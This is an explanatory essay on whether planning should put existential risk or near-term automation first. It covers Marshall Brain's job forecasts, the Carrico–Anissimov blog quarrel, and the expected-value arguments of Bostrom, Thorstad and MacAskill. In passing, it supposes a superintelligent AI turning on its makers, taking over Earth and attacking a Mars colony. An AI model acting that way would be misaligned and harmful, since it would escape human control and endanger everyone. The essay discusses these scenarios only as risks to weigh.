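# Existential Risk or Near-Term Robots and Automation: Which Should Come First in Planning for the Future

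## What is being compared, and how the dispute began

People who plan for the long-term future disagree about what to work on now. Some want to concentrate on dangers that could end human history or permanently cripple it, such as a superintelligent machine that nobody can control. Others would start with machines that people already live with or soon will, and with the problems they cause, such as lost wages, new weapons, and a widening gap between those who own robots and those who compete with them. The disagreement is partly about money, because foundations and ministries have limited budgets, and partly about learning, because the second group expects people to get better at handling extreme technology by first handling the ordinary kind. A small circle of bloggers, philosophers and futurists began arguing about this in the early 2000s, mostly online and often rudely.

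### Four terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. An asteroid big enough to kill everyone would be one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the idea in *Existential Risks* (2002), where he wrote of threats that could "destroy the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life" even if they left survivors. Extinction is easy to recognise, but it is harder to decide how much loss counts as drastic or how anyone would know that it was permanent. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) found the concept still not completely clear. She discusses, among other choices, whether to define the catastrophe as a loss of potential or as a loss of expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

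Near-term automation issues are the problems raised by robots and software already in use or close to it. One example is a supermarket cashier losing her job to a self-service checkout.

Dale Carrico, a rhetorician at Berkeley, coined the term "Superlative State" for an imagined end point of technology. One of his examples is physical immortality through medicine. He called the steps between the present and any such end point intermediate stages, each with its own problems and disputes. Superlative States and existential risks overlap only partly. Immortality would be a Superlative State, but most people would not consider it a catastrophe. An asteroid impact is an existential risk that does not involve technology. A superintelligent machine that turns on its makers would be both. An argument against dwelling on Superlative States therefore does not necessarily count against work on existential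 risk, and it does not count at all against watching for asteroids.

Priority at the margin means which cause should receive the next unit of money or work, given what each already receives. A foundation that can pay one more salary might have to choose between someone who studies engineered pandemics and someone who inspects warehouse robots. If there are already ten thousand robot inspectors and ten pandemic researchers, that matters to the choice, whichever problem the foundation thinks is larger.

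### Three claims that people run together

Three claims about existential risk need to be kept separate: that it is the larger problem, that it should get the next unit of effort, and that present problems should get none.

The size of a problem does not by itself show where additional money should go. An enormous problem may already have as many people as can usefully work on it, or no one may know what to do about it. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom reports that estimates of 10 to 20 percent for total existential risk this century are fairly typical among those who have looked into it, though they rest heavily on subjective judgement. Even if the risk is 20 percent, that figure does not show how much another million dollars would reduce it.

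A cause that deserves the next dollar does not necessarily deserve every dollar after it. As money moves into a cause, the best opportunities there get used up, and at some point the other cause offers more. A single donor is usually too small to change the balance between two causes and can reasonably give everything to one of them, but a government that did the same would be making a much stronger statement. In 2007 a commenter on Carrico's blog, who signed as "Utilitarian", imagined having a million dollars to divide between the poor of Botswana and the poor of San Francisco. The commenter argued that all of it should go to Botswana if it could relieve more than ten times as much poverty there, or save a hundred times as many lives, and added that this did not mean valuing San Franciscans less.

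Bostrom proposed a rule, Maxipok, that comes close to the claim that present problems should get nothing. The research organisation Forethought, in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), describes the rule as making the reduction of existential risk the "sole priority for temporally impartial altruists", meaning people who give no extra weight to a life for being lived sooner. Forethought rejects the rule because it thinks much else can shape the long-term future. But Maxipok is a rule for a certain kind of altruist, so even someone who accepts it need not conclude that a labour ministry should stop paying unemployment benefit.

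### Brain's robots

The concern about robots came first. In the summer of 2003, Marshall Brain, the founder of the website HowStuffWorks, began publishing a series of essays on automation. *Robotic Nation* starts with an ordinary Sunday on which Brain ordered his children's food at a McDonald's kiosk and also used a cash machine, an automated petrol pump and two self-service checkouts. He saw these five machines as an early sign of much wider automation.

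He expected systems of this kind to remove five million American retail jobs within about fifteen years. Humanoid robots would follow, and around 2030 a business owner could buy one for about $10,000, dismiss three cleaners who each worked six hours a day, and recover the price in four months. By 2055, he predicted, more than half of the American workforce would be unemployed. Brain got these dates by extrapolating Moore's law, the long-running trend by which processor power doubles every 18 to 24 months. He assumed a thousandfold gain every twenty years, estimated that the human brain performs a quadrillion operations a second, and concluded that a $1,000 computer could match it by about 2040. Robots still could not see, but he predicted significant progress in computer vision within twenty years and very fast change afterwards.

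He based his count of the losses on the 2000 census: 16 million jobs in manufacturing, at least 15 million in wholesale and retail, 10 million in hotels and restaurants, 6 million in construction and 3 million in transport. These add up to 50 million, or 44 percent of the 114 million employees in his figures. That is a little less than the half he announced, although he called the count conservative.

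Readers objected that earlier machines had created more jobs than they destroyed. Brain replied in *Robotic Nation FAQ* that no earlier invention had threatened half the labour force at once, that robots would build and repair other robots, and that productivity gains now went mostly to the wealthy. He also wrote that computers with the power of several human brains would amount to "a second intelligent species" competing directly with people for work. He was writing in 2003 and expected this species around 2030, so his forecast included both near-term automation issues and Superlative States.

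As a remedy, Brain proposed in *Robotic Freedom* to pay every citizen of the United States $25,000 a year out of a central account. His model was the Alaska Permanent Fund, which in 2002 paid each Alaskan about $1,500 from the state's oil. He suggested raising money from advertisements on the backs of banknotes, which would bring in perhaps $25 a person, and from auctions of radio spectrum, heavy taxes on "extreme" incomes, and a national mutual fund that might take a fifth of the shares of every corporation. He also listed a "robotic income tax", though he doubted that anyone would tax robot labour.

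Paying the full stipend to the nearly 300 million Americans of the time would cost about $7.5 trillion a year, and one of Brain's readers pointed out that the whole economy produced only $10 trillion. Brain replied that the payments would phase in over one or two decades, starting at $500 per person, and that the spending would make the economy grow. His plan relies heavily on growth from consumer spending, and he gave no model to support it.

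The forecast quickly attracted attention. Slashdot's *Will Humanoid Robots Take All the Jobs by 2050?* (2003), posted on 24 July, drew 1,457 comments on whether Brain was right or "full of it". Two weeks later, Wired News' *How Robots Will Steal Your Job* (2003) repeated the 2055 figure. By October, Brain (2003) was stressing the pleasant side of the same prediction, promising an endless vacation in *Relax, Wage Slaves*.

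### From basic income to "stage management"

One sympathetic reader was James Hughes, who taught health policy at Trinity College and ran the World Transhumanist Association, which favoured using technology to extend human capacities. Hughes (2003), in *Getting Paid in Our Jobless Future*, traced the idea back to a letter that 34 left-wing intellectuals sent to President Johnson in March 1964. They described three revolutions: one in weapons, which they said required new international arrangements to avoid apocalypse; one in human rights; and one in automation, which they said required a guaranteed income. They raised the dangers of annihilation and job loss together, without asking the President to choose between them.

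Hughes conceded that the signatories had been wrong about how soon the change would come. He also reported the sociologist Daniel Bell's 1965 reply to them, that real evidence of mass technological unemployment would have to show productivity and unemployment rising together across the whole economy. Hughes believed that 2003 met this test, because 2.7 million American jobs had disappeared since 2001 while output per hour rose. But two years of a weak recovery are little evidence for a claim about the next fifty years.

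Carrico wrote about the subject on 26 May 2004 in a post on his blog, Amor Mundi. Its title, *Robots: BIGness or Barbarity* (2004), puns on the initials of "basic income guarantee". Brain had written that day about a newspaper report that the industrial Midwest had lost nearly 700,000 manufacturing jobs since George W. Bush took office, and that the jobs replacing them paid much less. Brain expected the same to happen in services, with the wealth going to the people who owned the robots. Carrico cited this alongside Hughes's conclusion, in another column, that society would face a choice between "Luddism, barbarism or basic income", which he called "very clear-eyed and compelling". He did not mention extinction or superintelligence, or compare lost jobs with anything worse.

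Seventeen days later, on 12 June, Carrico published *The Politics of Progressive Technology Development* (2004), the essay that provided the dispute's vocabulary. It opens with a long list of Superlative States, including self-replicating nanoscale machinery that ends scarcity, physical immortality, travel through wormholes, hive minds and the Singularity (an abrupt break in history caused by runaway technology or superhuman minds). Most items on the list are desirable, but it ends with the clearest danger, arms races between AIs or uploaded minds.

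Carrico answered arguments from Superlative States with arguments from "stage management", which means dealing with the problems of each intermediate stage as it arrives. He expected people to meet the extreme technologies with whatever skills they had picked up on the way. He did not say that these technologies were impossible, and he granted that things would probably become "quite unexpectedly different quite unexpectedly soon". He also admitted he had enjoyed the speculation himself, but beyond that basic point he saw little benefit in dwelling on end states except entertainment. His position is nearly the reverse of the claim that present problems should get nothing. He noted that other progressive advocates of technology had already accused him of being conservative, stealthy or dishonest.

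Carrico's examples in this essay are the printing press and a cure for Parkinson's disease, and the essay does not discuss robots and jobs. Neither of the 2004 posts contrasts robots with existential risk. A reader finds that contrast only by comparing the two posts with each other and with Bostrom.

### The quarrel of 2007

Three years later the argument turned personal. When Carrico posted *More on Superlativity (The Exchange Continues)* on 7 September 2007, he was already well into a conversation with Michael Anissimov, a director of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The institute hoped to create a superhuman AI with benevolent goals before somebody else created a dangerous one. Anissimov had recommended a short text that sorted opinions about technology into four groups by the outcomes people expected: very good, very bad, broadly neutral, or extreme but possibly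 either good or bad.

The camps overlapped more than the tone of the dispute suggests. Carrico had praised Hughes's case for a basic income, yet Hughes (2007), in *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?*, told the institute's own Singularity Summit on 8 September that machine minds greater than human ones were very likely within fifty years. He added that people needed to take steps to keep those minds from threatening everyone else.

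In October the physicist Richard Jones, an outsider, joined the dispute. In *We will have the power of the gods* (2007), he used Carrico's phrase "superlative technology discourse" for talk that skips a technology's present and near-future issues and goes straight to its most radical projections. Transhumanists were unhappy, and Jones's *The uses and abuses of speculative futurism* (2007) records a lot of heated discussion on Carrico's blog and an extended reply from Anissimov. Carrico posted on the subject nearly every day in the last week of the month. On the 31st, in *Why Pay Attention to Marginal Techno Discourses?* (2007), he explained why he spent so much energy on a movement he considered tiny. He thought that powerful interests could easily borrow its way of talking, and that it showed in pure form what was diluted in mainstream talk about technology.

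Anissimov asked Carrico who he would be to question a majority that decided to fund artificial general intelligence and molecular nanotechnology, which Anissimov thought likely within a couple of decades. In *Superlativity as Anti-Democratizing* (2007), Carrico answered that he would be a citizen with a right to free speech. He added that anyone looking for "Robot Gods" in twenty years' time, which would be October 2027, would find them on the science fiction shelves, where they had always been.

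A blogger called Roko made a different case. He argued that accelerating technological change made it harder and harder to see far ahead, so somebody should keep watch and make contingency plans for what might come. Carrico denied that technology as a whole was accelerating, since some technologies sped up while others stalled. He then parodied the expected-value argument with a Professor Zed who might release a deadly "goofog". The chance was only 5 percent, but with billions of lives at stake, the parody went, an institute against goofog surely deserved a billion dollars. Carrico listed work on treatable diseases, renewable energy and basic income guarantees among the things that "timid types" would rather fund, so a basic income and the prevention of an extreme catastrophe were finally competing for the same money.

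Carrico was more direct the next day, 29 October. Anissimov had written that if a superintelligence was possible, people had a moral duty to make it as likely as they could that it would care about humanity. Carrico replied that he did not utterly discount the 5 percent risk his opponents liked to cite, or claim to be certain that nothing of the kind could happen, but he objected that such talk might divert budgets from more urgent needs. He named malware, automated weapons and surveillance as areas where software could really do catastrophic harm, and he wanted international conventions and policing to deal with them. He also restated his support for a basic income, though his reasons had changed since 2004. He now argued, without mentioning workers displaced by robots, that it would protect people from exploitation by elites and support citizens who created, edited and organised things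 together online.

A commenter called "Utilitarian" came closest to the ranking that later readers have taken for granted. Utilitarian summarised Carrico's views in ten points, agreeing with some of them, and wrote that Carrico gave much less weight to the argument that reducing existential risk should be "our overwhelming ethical priority". Utilitarian found Bostrom's argument convincing and said that it led to placing "less weight on near-term well-being than on the further future". Carrico answered that he had no objection to democratic deliberation about risks, including existential ones, but he objected to professional futurists who dwelt on extreme dangers in a way that, in his view, helped to concentrate police power and enrich defence contractors.

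The claim that robots matter less than existential risk is a reconstruction, since nobody in these exchanges stated it explicitly. Bostrom argued for putting existential risk first, and "Utilitarian" drew a consequence for near-term well-being in general. To get from there to robots, one has to add that lost jobs and unsafe machines are part of near-term well-being. That step is reasonable for lost jobs but shakier for automated weapons, which Carrico counted among present problems and which might well also concern someone worried about human survival.

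## The case for putting existential risk first

The argument that persuaded "Utilitarian" is short and relies almost entirely on one very large number. Bostrom made it in two papers ten years apart, neither of which is about jobs or robots. The argument's implications for jobs and robots depend on how one compares losses people can recover from with losses they cannot.

### The size of the future

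*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins by estimating how many people could live if humanity spread beyond the Earth. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them would forgo more than ten trillion potential lives. If the people were simulations running on star-powered computers, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second. On these estimates, a utilitarian, who wants the greatest possible total well-being, would apparently do best by speeding up technology, even slightly.

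Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian's priority "number one, two, three and four" should be to reduce existential risk. He reasoned that galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause or prevent lasts years or decades. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, so raising the chance of having that future by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years or more.

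The argument also works without the galaxies. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, his paper of 2013, Bostrom gave a version in which nobody leaves the Earth. Suppose that the planet stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each of whom lives for a century. That makes ten million centuries with a billion lives in each, or 10¹⁶ lives. Now suppose that some project lowers the probability of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻⁸. The expected gain is

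10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives,

or a hundred million. On this reckoning a project with an almost invisible effect on the risk does more good than saving the population of a large country.

To accept the result, one has to believe that future lives count as much as present ones, that there may be very many of them and that they will mostly be worth living. Bostrom thought that these beliefs were common well outside utilitarianism. He argued that someone who values friendship, noble character or beauty more than pleasure will reach the same conclusion, as long as she does not care less about a person because he lives later or because many others are also doing well. Discounting later lives modestly would not change the conclusion. One also has to believe that extinction is final, which is hard to dispute.

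The example is weakest on its remaining premise, that somebody can lower the probability. Bostrom simply assumed the figure of 10⁻⁸. No instrument could detect a change that small, so a donor cannot check a claim that a project will produce it.

### Why lost jobs rank lower

80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks* argues for putting these risks first because, as long as civilisation continues, people will have the chance to solve their other problems. The philosopher Derek Parfit made a similar point in 1984 by comparing a war that kills 99 percent of humanity with one that kills everyone. The first would be a disaster that took centuries to repair. He thought the second would be many times worse, because nobody would be left to rebuild and all later generations would be lost.

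Mass unemployment is much milder than Parfit's first war. If an automation disaster far worse than the one Brain predicted made life everywhere on Earth only half as good as it should have been for a century, and life then recovered, the loss would be half a century's worth of value out of the ten million centuries in Bostrom's example. Lowering the probability of extinction by five millionths of one percentage point would be worth as much as preventing that disaster. This comparison depends on the recovery, because a permanent and large enough loss would itself be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, and this reason for ranking it lower would no longer apply.

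Since size alone does not settle where the next dollar should go, people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money and time, ask about three things: scale, neglectedness and tractability. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the problem. Neglectedness is how little effort the problem receives relative to its size, and tractability is how much of it extra effort would solve. One can write the good done by an extra dollar as a product:

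(good done per share of the problem solved) × (share solved per percentage increase in effort) × (percentage increase in effort per extra dollar)

Bostrom's argument makes the first factor enormous, and there is a case that the third is large too. Safety from extinction is a global public good, meaning that every country benefits no matter who pays for it. Even the largest country therefore receives only part of the benefit of its own spending and would rather let others pay. Most of the possible beneficiaries have not been born, so they cannot vote or donate. Workers displaced by automation are often badly served, but they can vote, and some have unions. The philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, has complained that the world spends more on ice cream than on preventing such a catastrophe.

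The middle factor favours helping workers. A labour ministry knows how to pay unemployment benefit and can count who received it and who found another job. For existential risk, nobody knows the middle factor to within several powers of ten. A donor who thinks it is close to zero can accept everything Bostrom wrote about the size of the future and still give to retraining schemes.

### The invented menace

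Three days before *Why Pay Attention to Marginal Techno Discourses?*, Carrico posted a parody of this reasoning, in which the narrator uses a 5 percent chance of Professor Zed's goofog to argue for a billion-dollar institute. For readers unmoved by a billion deaths, the narrator raises the toll to two billion and then five, pointing out that in a thought experiment he can raise it as often as he likes. Carrico had found a real weakness in the reasoning, which is that anyone can make the case more persuasive just by writing down a larger number of victims.

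At 5 percent, though, the calculation favours the institute. A 5 percent chance of five billion deaths means 250 million expected deaths. If the institute reduced that risk by a thousandth, it would save 250,000 lives at $4,000 each, which is cheap for any rich country's health service. The joke depends on the reader knowing that Carrico made up the 5 percent. The next day he accused his opponents of making up their figures too, and said they could not define "intelligence" or "friendliness" to the satisfaction of people in the relevant fields.

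"Utilitarian" had already asked the critics for their own estimate. One replied that a number would only give "a false sense of precision", then put the chance of an enthusiastic amateur building an AI by accident over Christmas at zero. "Utilitarian" agreed about the amateur but was more hopeful that published research might lead future corporate or military projects to take safety seriously. "Utilitarian" also wanted a professional survey of AI researchers and offered to pay for one. Researchers have since carried out such surveys, which make it harder to claim that only enthusiasts believe in the danger. But the experts are also guessing, so Carrico's complaint about where the number comes from is still partly justified.

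The same commenter, "Utilitarian", wrote that serious investment in looking for asteroids came late because people waited for more certainty about the danger than they should have. This is the kind of mistake the existential-risk camp fears, in which sensible people ignore an unlikely disaster until somebody proves that it is likely. The example is a weaker guide to superintelligence, because there is no record of earlier superintelligences from which to estimate the risk. Astronomers could work out how often large rocks hit the Earth by counting craters and calculating orbits, even before they had found the next one.

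Spending on safety can also make things worse. Ord and others oppose research on deflecting asteroids, because the same technology would have military and mining uses that are more likely to send an asteroid towards the Earth than away from it. When the threat is wholly invented, we can't tell whether spending would help or harm, because for every goofog that the institute prevents, one can imagine another that its own laboratory releases. A proposal to reduce a risk therefore needs to explain why the money would lower the probability. This is easy to explain for telescopes, but Professor Zed's opponents have no such explanation, and an AI safety project has to make its case in detail.

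### Fanaticism

Another commenter on Carrico's blog replied to "Utilitarian" by citing a 1959 interview in which Bertrand Russell defined fanaticism as thinking one matter so important that it outweighs everything else. Russell's example was a person so appalled by cruelty to dogs that they thought no other cruelty worth objecting to. He recommended acting only on what is probably true, at least when a mistake would be utterly disastrous.

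"Utilitarian" replied that this rule would forbid almost all political activity, since one person's chance of changing a policy is closer to 0.00001 than to 0.51. It would also forbid giving to malaria or cancer research. This is a fair answer to a rule against long shots, but campaigners and medical researchers have succeeded often enough for an outsider to estimate the odds, while preventing extinction leaves no such record.

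Philosophers now use the word more narrowly, for letting a tiny probability of an enormous gain outweigh a near-certain ordinary good. Some defenders of existential-risk work deny that they need to do this. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an online critique of the philosopher David Thorstad, quotes Nick Beckstead's view that it would "seem overconfident" to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving for a billion years. If he is right, a long future is a reasonable possibility. But a donor's decision also depends on the chance that a particular grant makes the difference, which may be minute; Bostrom's example relies on a difference in probability of 10⁻⁸.

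In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, Bentham's Bulldog (2025) argues that there is a non-zero chance of producing infinite value in the far future, and that for anyone willing to be fanatical, this chance outweighs everything else. But the same reasoning applies to paying a cashier's rent, since she or her children might conceivably produce infinite value. Paying her rent and reducing existential risk then both have infinite expected value, so the calculation no longer ranks one above the other. The case for putting existential risk first is therefore stronger if it uses finite values.

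### People who do not exist yet

Almost all of the 10¹⁶ lives in the example belong to people who will exist only if things go well. Many readers doubt that failing to bring a person into existence can wrong her, and some doubt that her absence is a loss. A "person-affecting" view gives weight mainly to people who exist now or will exist whatever we do. On this view, extinction is bad because it cuts short the lives of people alive at the time.

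On this view, Bostrom calculated, sudden extinction would take an average of about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people alive when he wrote. He put this harm in the same general range as the harms of poverty, hunger and disease, and concluded that existential risk would be "a very important but not completely dominating concern". What someone should work on would then depend on detailed calculations of where they could contribute most.

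If we count only the six billion people who already exist, lowering the probability of extinction by 10⁻⁸ saves sixty lives in expectation instead of a hundred million, and a good road-safety scheme could save more. Lowering it by a full percentage point would still save sixty million. So a person who cares only about the living may well put existential risk first, but she needs to believe that the risk is substantial and that people can do something about it, because she cannot count future lives to make up for a negligible effect.

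Bostrom tried to restore part of the argument. Because technological forecasting has a poor record, he argued, we should give people now alive at least a 1 percent chance of living to enjoy the settlement of space, perhaps for billions of years. That chance might be worth an astronomical amount to them. But this argument again relies on the small probabilities and huge rewards that critics had objected to. It also changes the advice, because people who hope to live that long need the technology to arrive before they die. Bostrom granted that they therefore have to balance safety against speed.

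Some reasons to mind extinction don't depend on either view. Extinction would leave humanity's projects unfinished and end every nation, culture and family, along with art and science. These reasons can make survival very important, but nobody has shown how to multiply them by 10¹⁶.

### Thorstad's calculation

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad (2023) granted his opponents nearly all of their ethical assumptions for the sake of argument, including that possible people count morally and that we should maximise expected value. He then asked what happens if humanity also has to survive the next century and the one after that.

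He started from a simple model that he credits to Ord. Every century that humanity survives is worth the same amount, v. Every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. The chance of getting through the first century is 1 − r, the chance of getting through two is (1 − r)², and so on, which makes the expected value of the whole future

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

Suppose that somebody now cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later centuries as they were. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Surviving it is worth v/r, counting this century and the expected value of all those after it. The gain is therefore

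fr × v/r = fv.

The value of halving this century's risk does not depend on how large the risk, r, is. If r is 20 percent, halving it adds ten percentage points to the chance of survival, but the future it protects is worth only five centuries on average. If r is 2 percent, halving it adds one point and protects a future worth fifty centuries. In both cases the gain is half a century's worth of value. Even eliminating this century's risk would be worth no more than v, the value of one century. Cutting it by a trillionth would be worth a trillionth of a century, and Thorstad suggests that lifting several people out of poverty might be worth more.

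If reductions in risk are measured in percentage points instead of fractions, a given reduction is worth less when the risk is higher. Lowering the risk by a tenth of a percentage point is worth a hundred times as much when the risk is 0.2 percent as when it is 20 percent. A dangerous world is likely to end soon anyway, so saving it from one danger adds less time.

If existential risk is 20 percent in every century, then at Bostrom's rate of a billion lives a century, lowering the present risk by 10⁻⁸ is worth fifty lives. Bostrom's figure is a hundred million because he assumes that humanity would last all ten million centuries if it survived the present danger.

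Thorstad tried several ways to strengthen the pessimist's case. If the value of each century grows linearly, cutting a 20 percent risk by a tenth is still worth only half as much as the present century. If value grows with the square of the number of centuries, the same cut is worth 4.5 centuries. If it grows with the cube, which might describe people settling space in every direction at once, the cut is worth 60.5 centuries, though less if settlement starts late. He also considered an action that lowers the risk in every future century. At 20 percent risk, a permanent cut of a tenth is worth five ninths of a century, and a permanent cut of nine tenths is worth 45 centuries. These gains are considerable but far smaller than the figures in *Astronomical Waste*.

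### A short period of danger

The pessimist's best reply is that the risk will fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that a civilisation enters a "time of perils" when it acquires technology that can destroy it, and that civilisations which learn to limit themselves are safe afterwards. If humanity is in such a period now, surviving this century is worth far more than v/r, because a long and safe future would follow.

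Let the dangerous period last N centuries, and let S be the value of the safe future that follows it. Thorstad shows that cutting this century's risk by f is then worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) S.

The first part is never more than one century's worth of value. The second can be huge, provided that the danger passes quickly and the later risk is very low. With a risk of 20 percent a century during the dangerous period, cutting the present century's risk by a tenth is worth the following numbers of centuries:

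| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of the coming weekend but will have a long and happy life if she survives. She should spend heavily to survive the weekend. If the same daily danger lasts all year, she will almost certainly die whatever she does, so she would do better to enjoy the time she has.

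Under the same formula, Bostrom's figure of a hundred million lives requires the danger to end with this century and the risk to fall afterwards to about one in ten million per century. That is a strong claim about the future, and Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for it. Pessimists think the risk is high because people have built technologies of unprecedented power, but later technologies will presumably be even more powerful, which suggests that the risk should rise.

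Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would become wiser. Thorstad answers that they give few details about how this would happen or how much it would help. If all nations united and acted for everybody, the governments of India and China, which each contain more than 15 percent of the world's people, would have less than seven times as many people to care about. Even for a country with 5 percent, the factor would be only twenty, and the pessimist needs a much larger change. The appeal to wisdom also brings the two camps of 2007 closer than they might have liked. If safety depends on people learning to manage dangerous technology, someone has to explain where they will learn it, as Carrico did.

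The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner offered a more detailed mechanism. As people grow richer, an extra purchase matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so a sensible society moves workers and research from consumption into safety until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments available, but he objects that in the model danger comes from consumption, whereas the pessimists mostly fear new technology. He also objects that the result holds only if societies allocate resources optimally, and the same pessimists complain that societies have badly underfunded safety so far.

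Settling other planets would protect people against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but natural risks are a small part of the total. Ord puts the total existential risk this century at one in six, and the risk from all natural causes at about one in ten thousand. Settlement would also probably not protect people from a hostile superintelligence, since one that had taken over the Earth could go on to attack a colony on Mars.

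Thorstad left largely unexamined the route that many people who worry about AI have in mind. A superintelligence that turned out well might manage all the other dangers, so humanity would face the risk of building it once rather than every century. In another paper, which Riley Harris has summarised, Thorstad argued against the idea that machines will become many times more intelligent than people within months or years. He wrote that discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, and that slow progress in one component can hold up the rest. But his figures on computing end in 2022, which makes them poor evidence about the systems of 2026. For humanity to face the risk only once, fast progress is not enough. The machine also has to be safe, and it or its owners have to stay in control for a very long time without becoming a catastrophe themselves.

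Uncertainty about the size of the constant annual risk slightly strengthens the defenders' case. *Extinction risk and longtermism* cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who thought that a widely used figure of 0.1 percent a year was at least ten times too high. Someone who finds 0.1 percent and 0.01 percent equally credible should average the lengths of the futures they imply, about 1,000 and 10,000 years. The result is 5,500 years, much longer than the roughly 1,800 years implied by averaging the risks.

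A more serious reply is that the argument does not require confidence in the time of perils. In an online discussion, Thorstad agreed that even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong version can restore astronomical value on many assumptions. A one-in-a-million chance of 10³⁸ lives is still worth 10³² lives in expectation. He does not expect any single objection to defeat the whole case, and prefers to reduce the total by orders of magnitude with one consideration after another. But a defence that depends on a one-in-a-million chance is again open to the charge of fanaticism, and Beckstead's answer cannot be used this time.

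Thorstad's result is compatible with substantial work on existential risk. He allows that some projects may be justified by their benefits to people alive today. But on his calculation, such work is no longer certain to be many orders of magnitude more valuable than everything else. A programme for displaced workers can then compete with it, and which should come first depends on their costs and results.

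### Surviving or flourishing

William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, accepts that the far future matters enormously but questions whether ensuring survival is the best way to improve it. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) separates the chance that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century, which he calls Surviving, from the expected value of the future if it does, which he calls Flourishing. He measures Flourishing against a "best feasible" future, in which things go better than in 99.99 percent of the cases one can foresee.

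He suggests, as numbers close to his own views, an 80 percent chance that people survive and a future that, if they do, is only 10 percent as good as the best possible. Eliminating every threat to survival would raise the chance of that future by 20 percentage points, an expected gain of 2 percent of the best future's value. Making the future as good as possible without making it any safer would raise its value from 10 to 100 percent in the 80 percent of cases where people survive, an expected gain of 72 percent, or 36 times as much. Improving the future from 10 to 12.5 percent of the best would do as much good as eliminating the risk.

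MacAskill thinks that Flourishing is also more neglected, because people have a self-interested reason to avoid catastrophe but hardly any to ask whether a pleasant future falls far short of what it could have been. He is much less sure that anyone can make progress on it, so he claims only that the two kinds of work are "in the same ballpark". This caution is sensible, since the factor of 36 compares complete solutions to the two problems, and nobody has either. The 10 percent is also a judgement about value that no survey or experiment could confirm, and someone who thinks that most surviving futures would be close to the best will get the opposite ranking from the same method.

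His argument challenges the view that extinction is the only long-term concern, but it does not imply that additional money should go to workers threatened by automation, such as supermarket cashiers. He argues that a society like ours, without its worst faults and with plenty of everything people now want, might still fall far short of the best future. He recommends several kinds of work, including preventing a small group from using advanced AI to seize power, giving AI systems good values of their own, and deciding carefully who may claim resources in space. The first resembles a worry Brain raised in 2003, when he asked what would happen to everyone else once a few people owned the robots.

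## The case for working on present technology first

Bostrom and MacAskill start from the far future and work back to what a donor should do now. Carrico wanted people to start with the technology in front of them. His essay of June 2004, *The Politics of Progressive Technology Development*, contains no estimates of probability or value. Its argument has four steps:

1. Extreme technology arrives only through intermediate stages.
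2. Beyond a basic point, people who live before a Superlative State can say little that is useful about the special problems it would bring.
3. Each intermediate stage has difficulties and disputes of its own, and thinking about the end point almost never helps to settle them.
4. In solving those problems, people acquire the means to solve later ones, probably including those that come with extreme technology.

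Carrico concluded that reformers should deal with "the proximate before the distant". He also argued, on tactical grounds, that moderate aims frighten fewer people and make it easier to find allies. This is sensible advice for a campaigner, but it does not show that moderate aims do more good.

Carrico used a cure for Parkinson's disease as an example of how focusing on an end point can distract from present decisions. Opponents of genetic medicine and people who hope it will make them immortal both treat such a cure as a step toward eternal life. Carrico asked how talk of eternal life could help anyone weigh the costs and benefits of treating a particular disease. The same applies to much work on robots. An inspector deciding whether a warehouse robot may work next to people needs to know how hard its arm hits and how quickly it stops, which she will not learn from a theory of superintelligence.

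Parkinson's disease is a convenient example, though, because doctors do no harm by ignoring immortality. Sometimes the end point matters early. Builders need to know before laying foundations whether they will support two storeys or forty, because foundations can't easily be changed later.

### Distraction, contempt and hype

Carrico expected that too much attention to Superlative States would distract advocates of technology from the urgent problems of the intermediate stages. It would lead both advocates and critics to look down on those stages as modest. It would also make advocates impatient, vulnerable to hype, and careless about negotiating with everyone who had a stake in the outcome.

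Bostrom's arithmetic could lead to contempt for work on present technology. Someone who calculates that a tiny change in the probability of extinction is worth as much as preventing a century of worldwide hardship may find it hard to care about a safer warehouse robot. But that reaction isn't evidence that the calculation is wrong.

Carrico (2013), in *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains*, listed technological promises that had come to nothing, such as nuclear power too cheap to meter and the paperless office. Another was that robots would automate production and bring prosperity and leisure to everybody. Without strong unions or progressive taxes, Carrico wrote, the result was more than a generation of growing wealth at the top and growing insecurity for most other people. Brain had feared a similar outcome from humanoid robots, but on Carrico's account it happened without them.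 However, a list of broken promises is limited evidence about danger, because nuclear weapons worked even though nuclear power was much more expensive than its promoters had said.

Carrico did not measure any of these effects, so his essay cannot show whether concern about extinction takes money and attention away from present problems. Finding out would require evidence from budgets and news coverage.

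### Jones's complaint about futurists

Richard Jones reached similar conclusions as a laboratory scientist. In *The uses and abuses of speculative futurism* and the comments below it, he wrote that transhumanists did not realise how few informed outsiders believed in the full version of molecular manufacturing, in which machines build almost anything atom by atom. He also thought a list of technically plausible inventions was a poor forecast, because social and economic conditions determine which ones people adopt. He added that some advances, including artificial general intelligence, need conceptual breakthroughs whose nature or timing nobody can predict.

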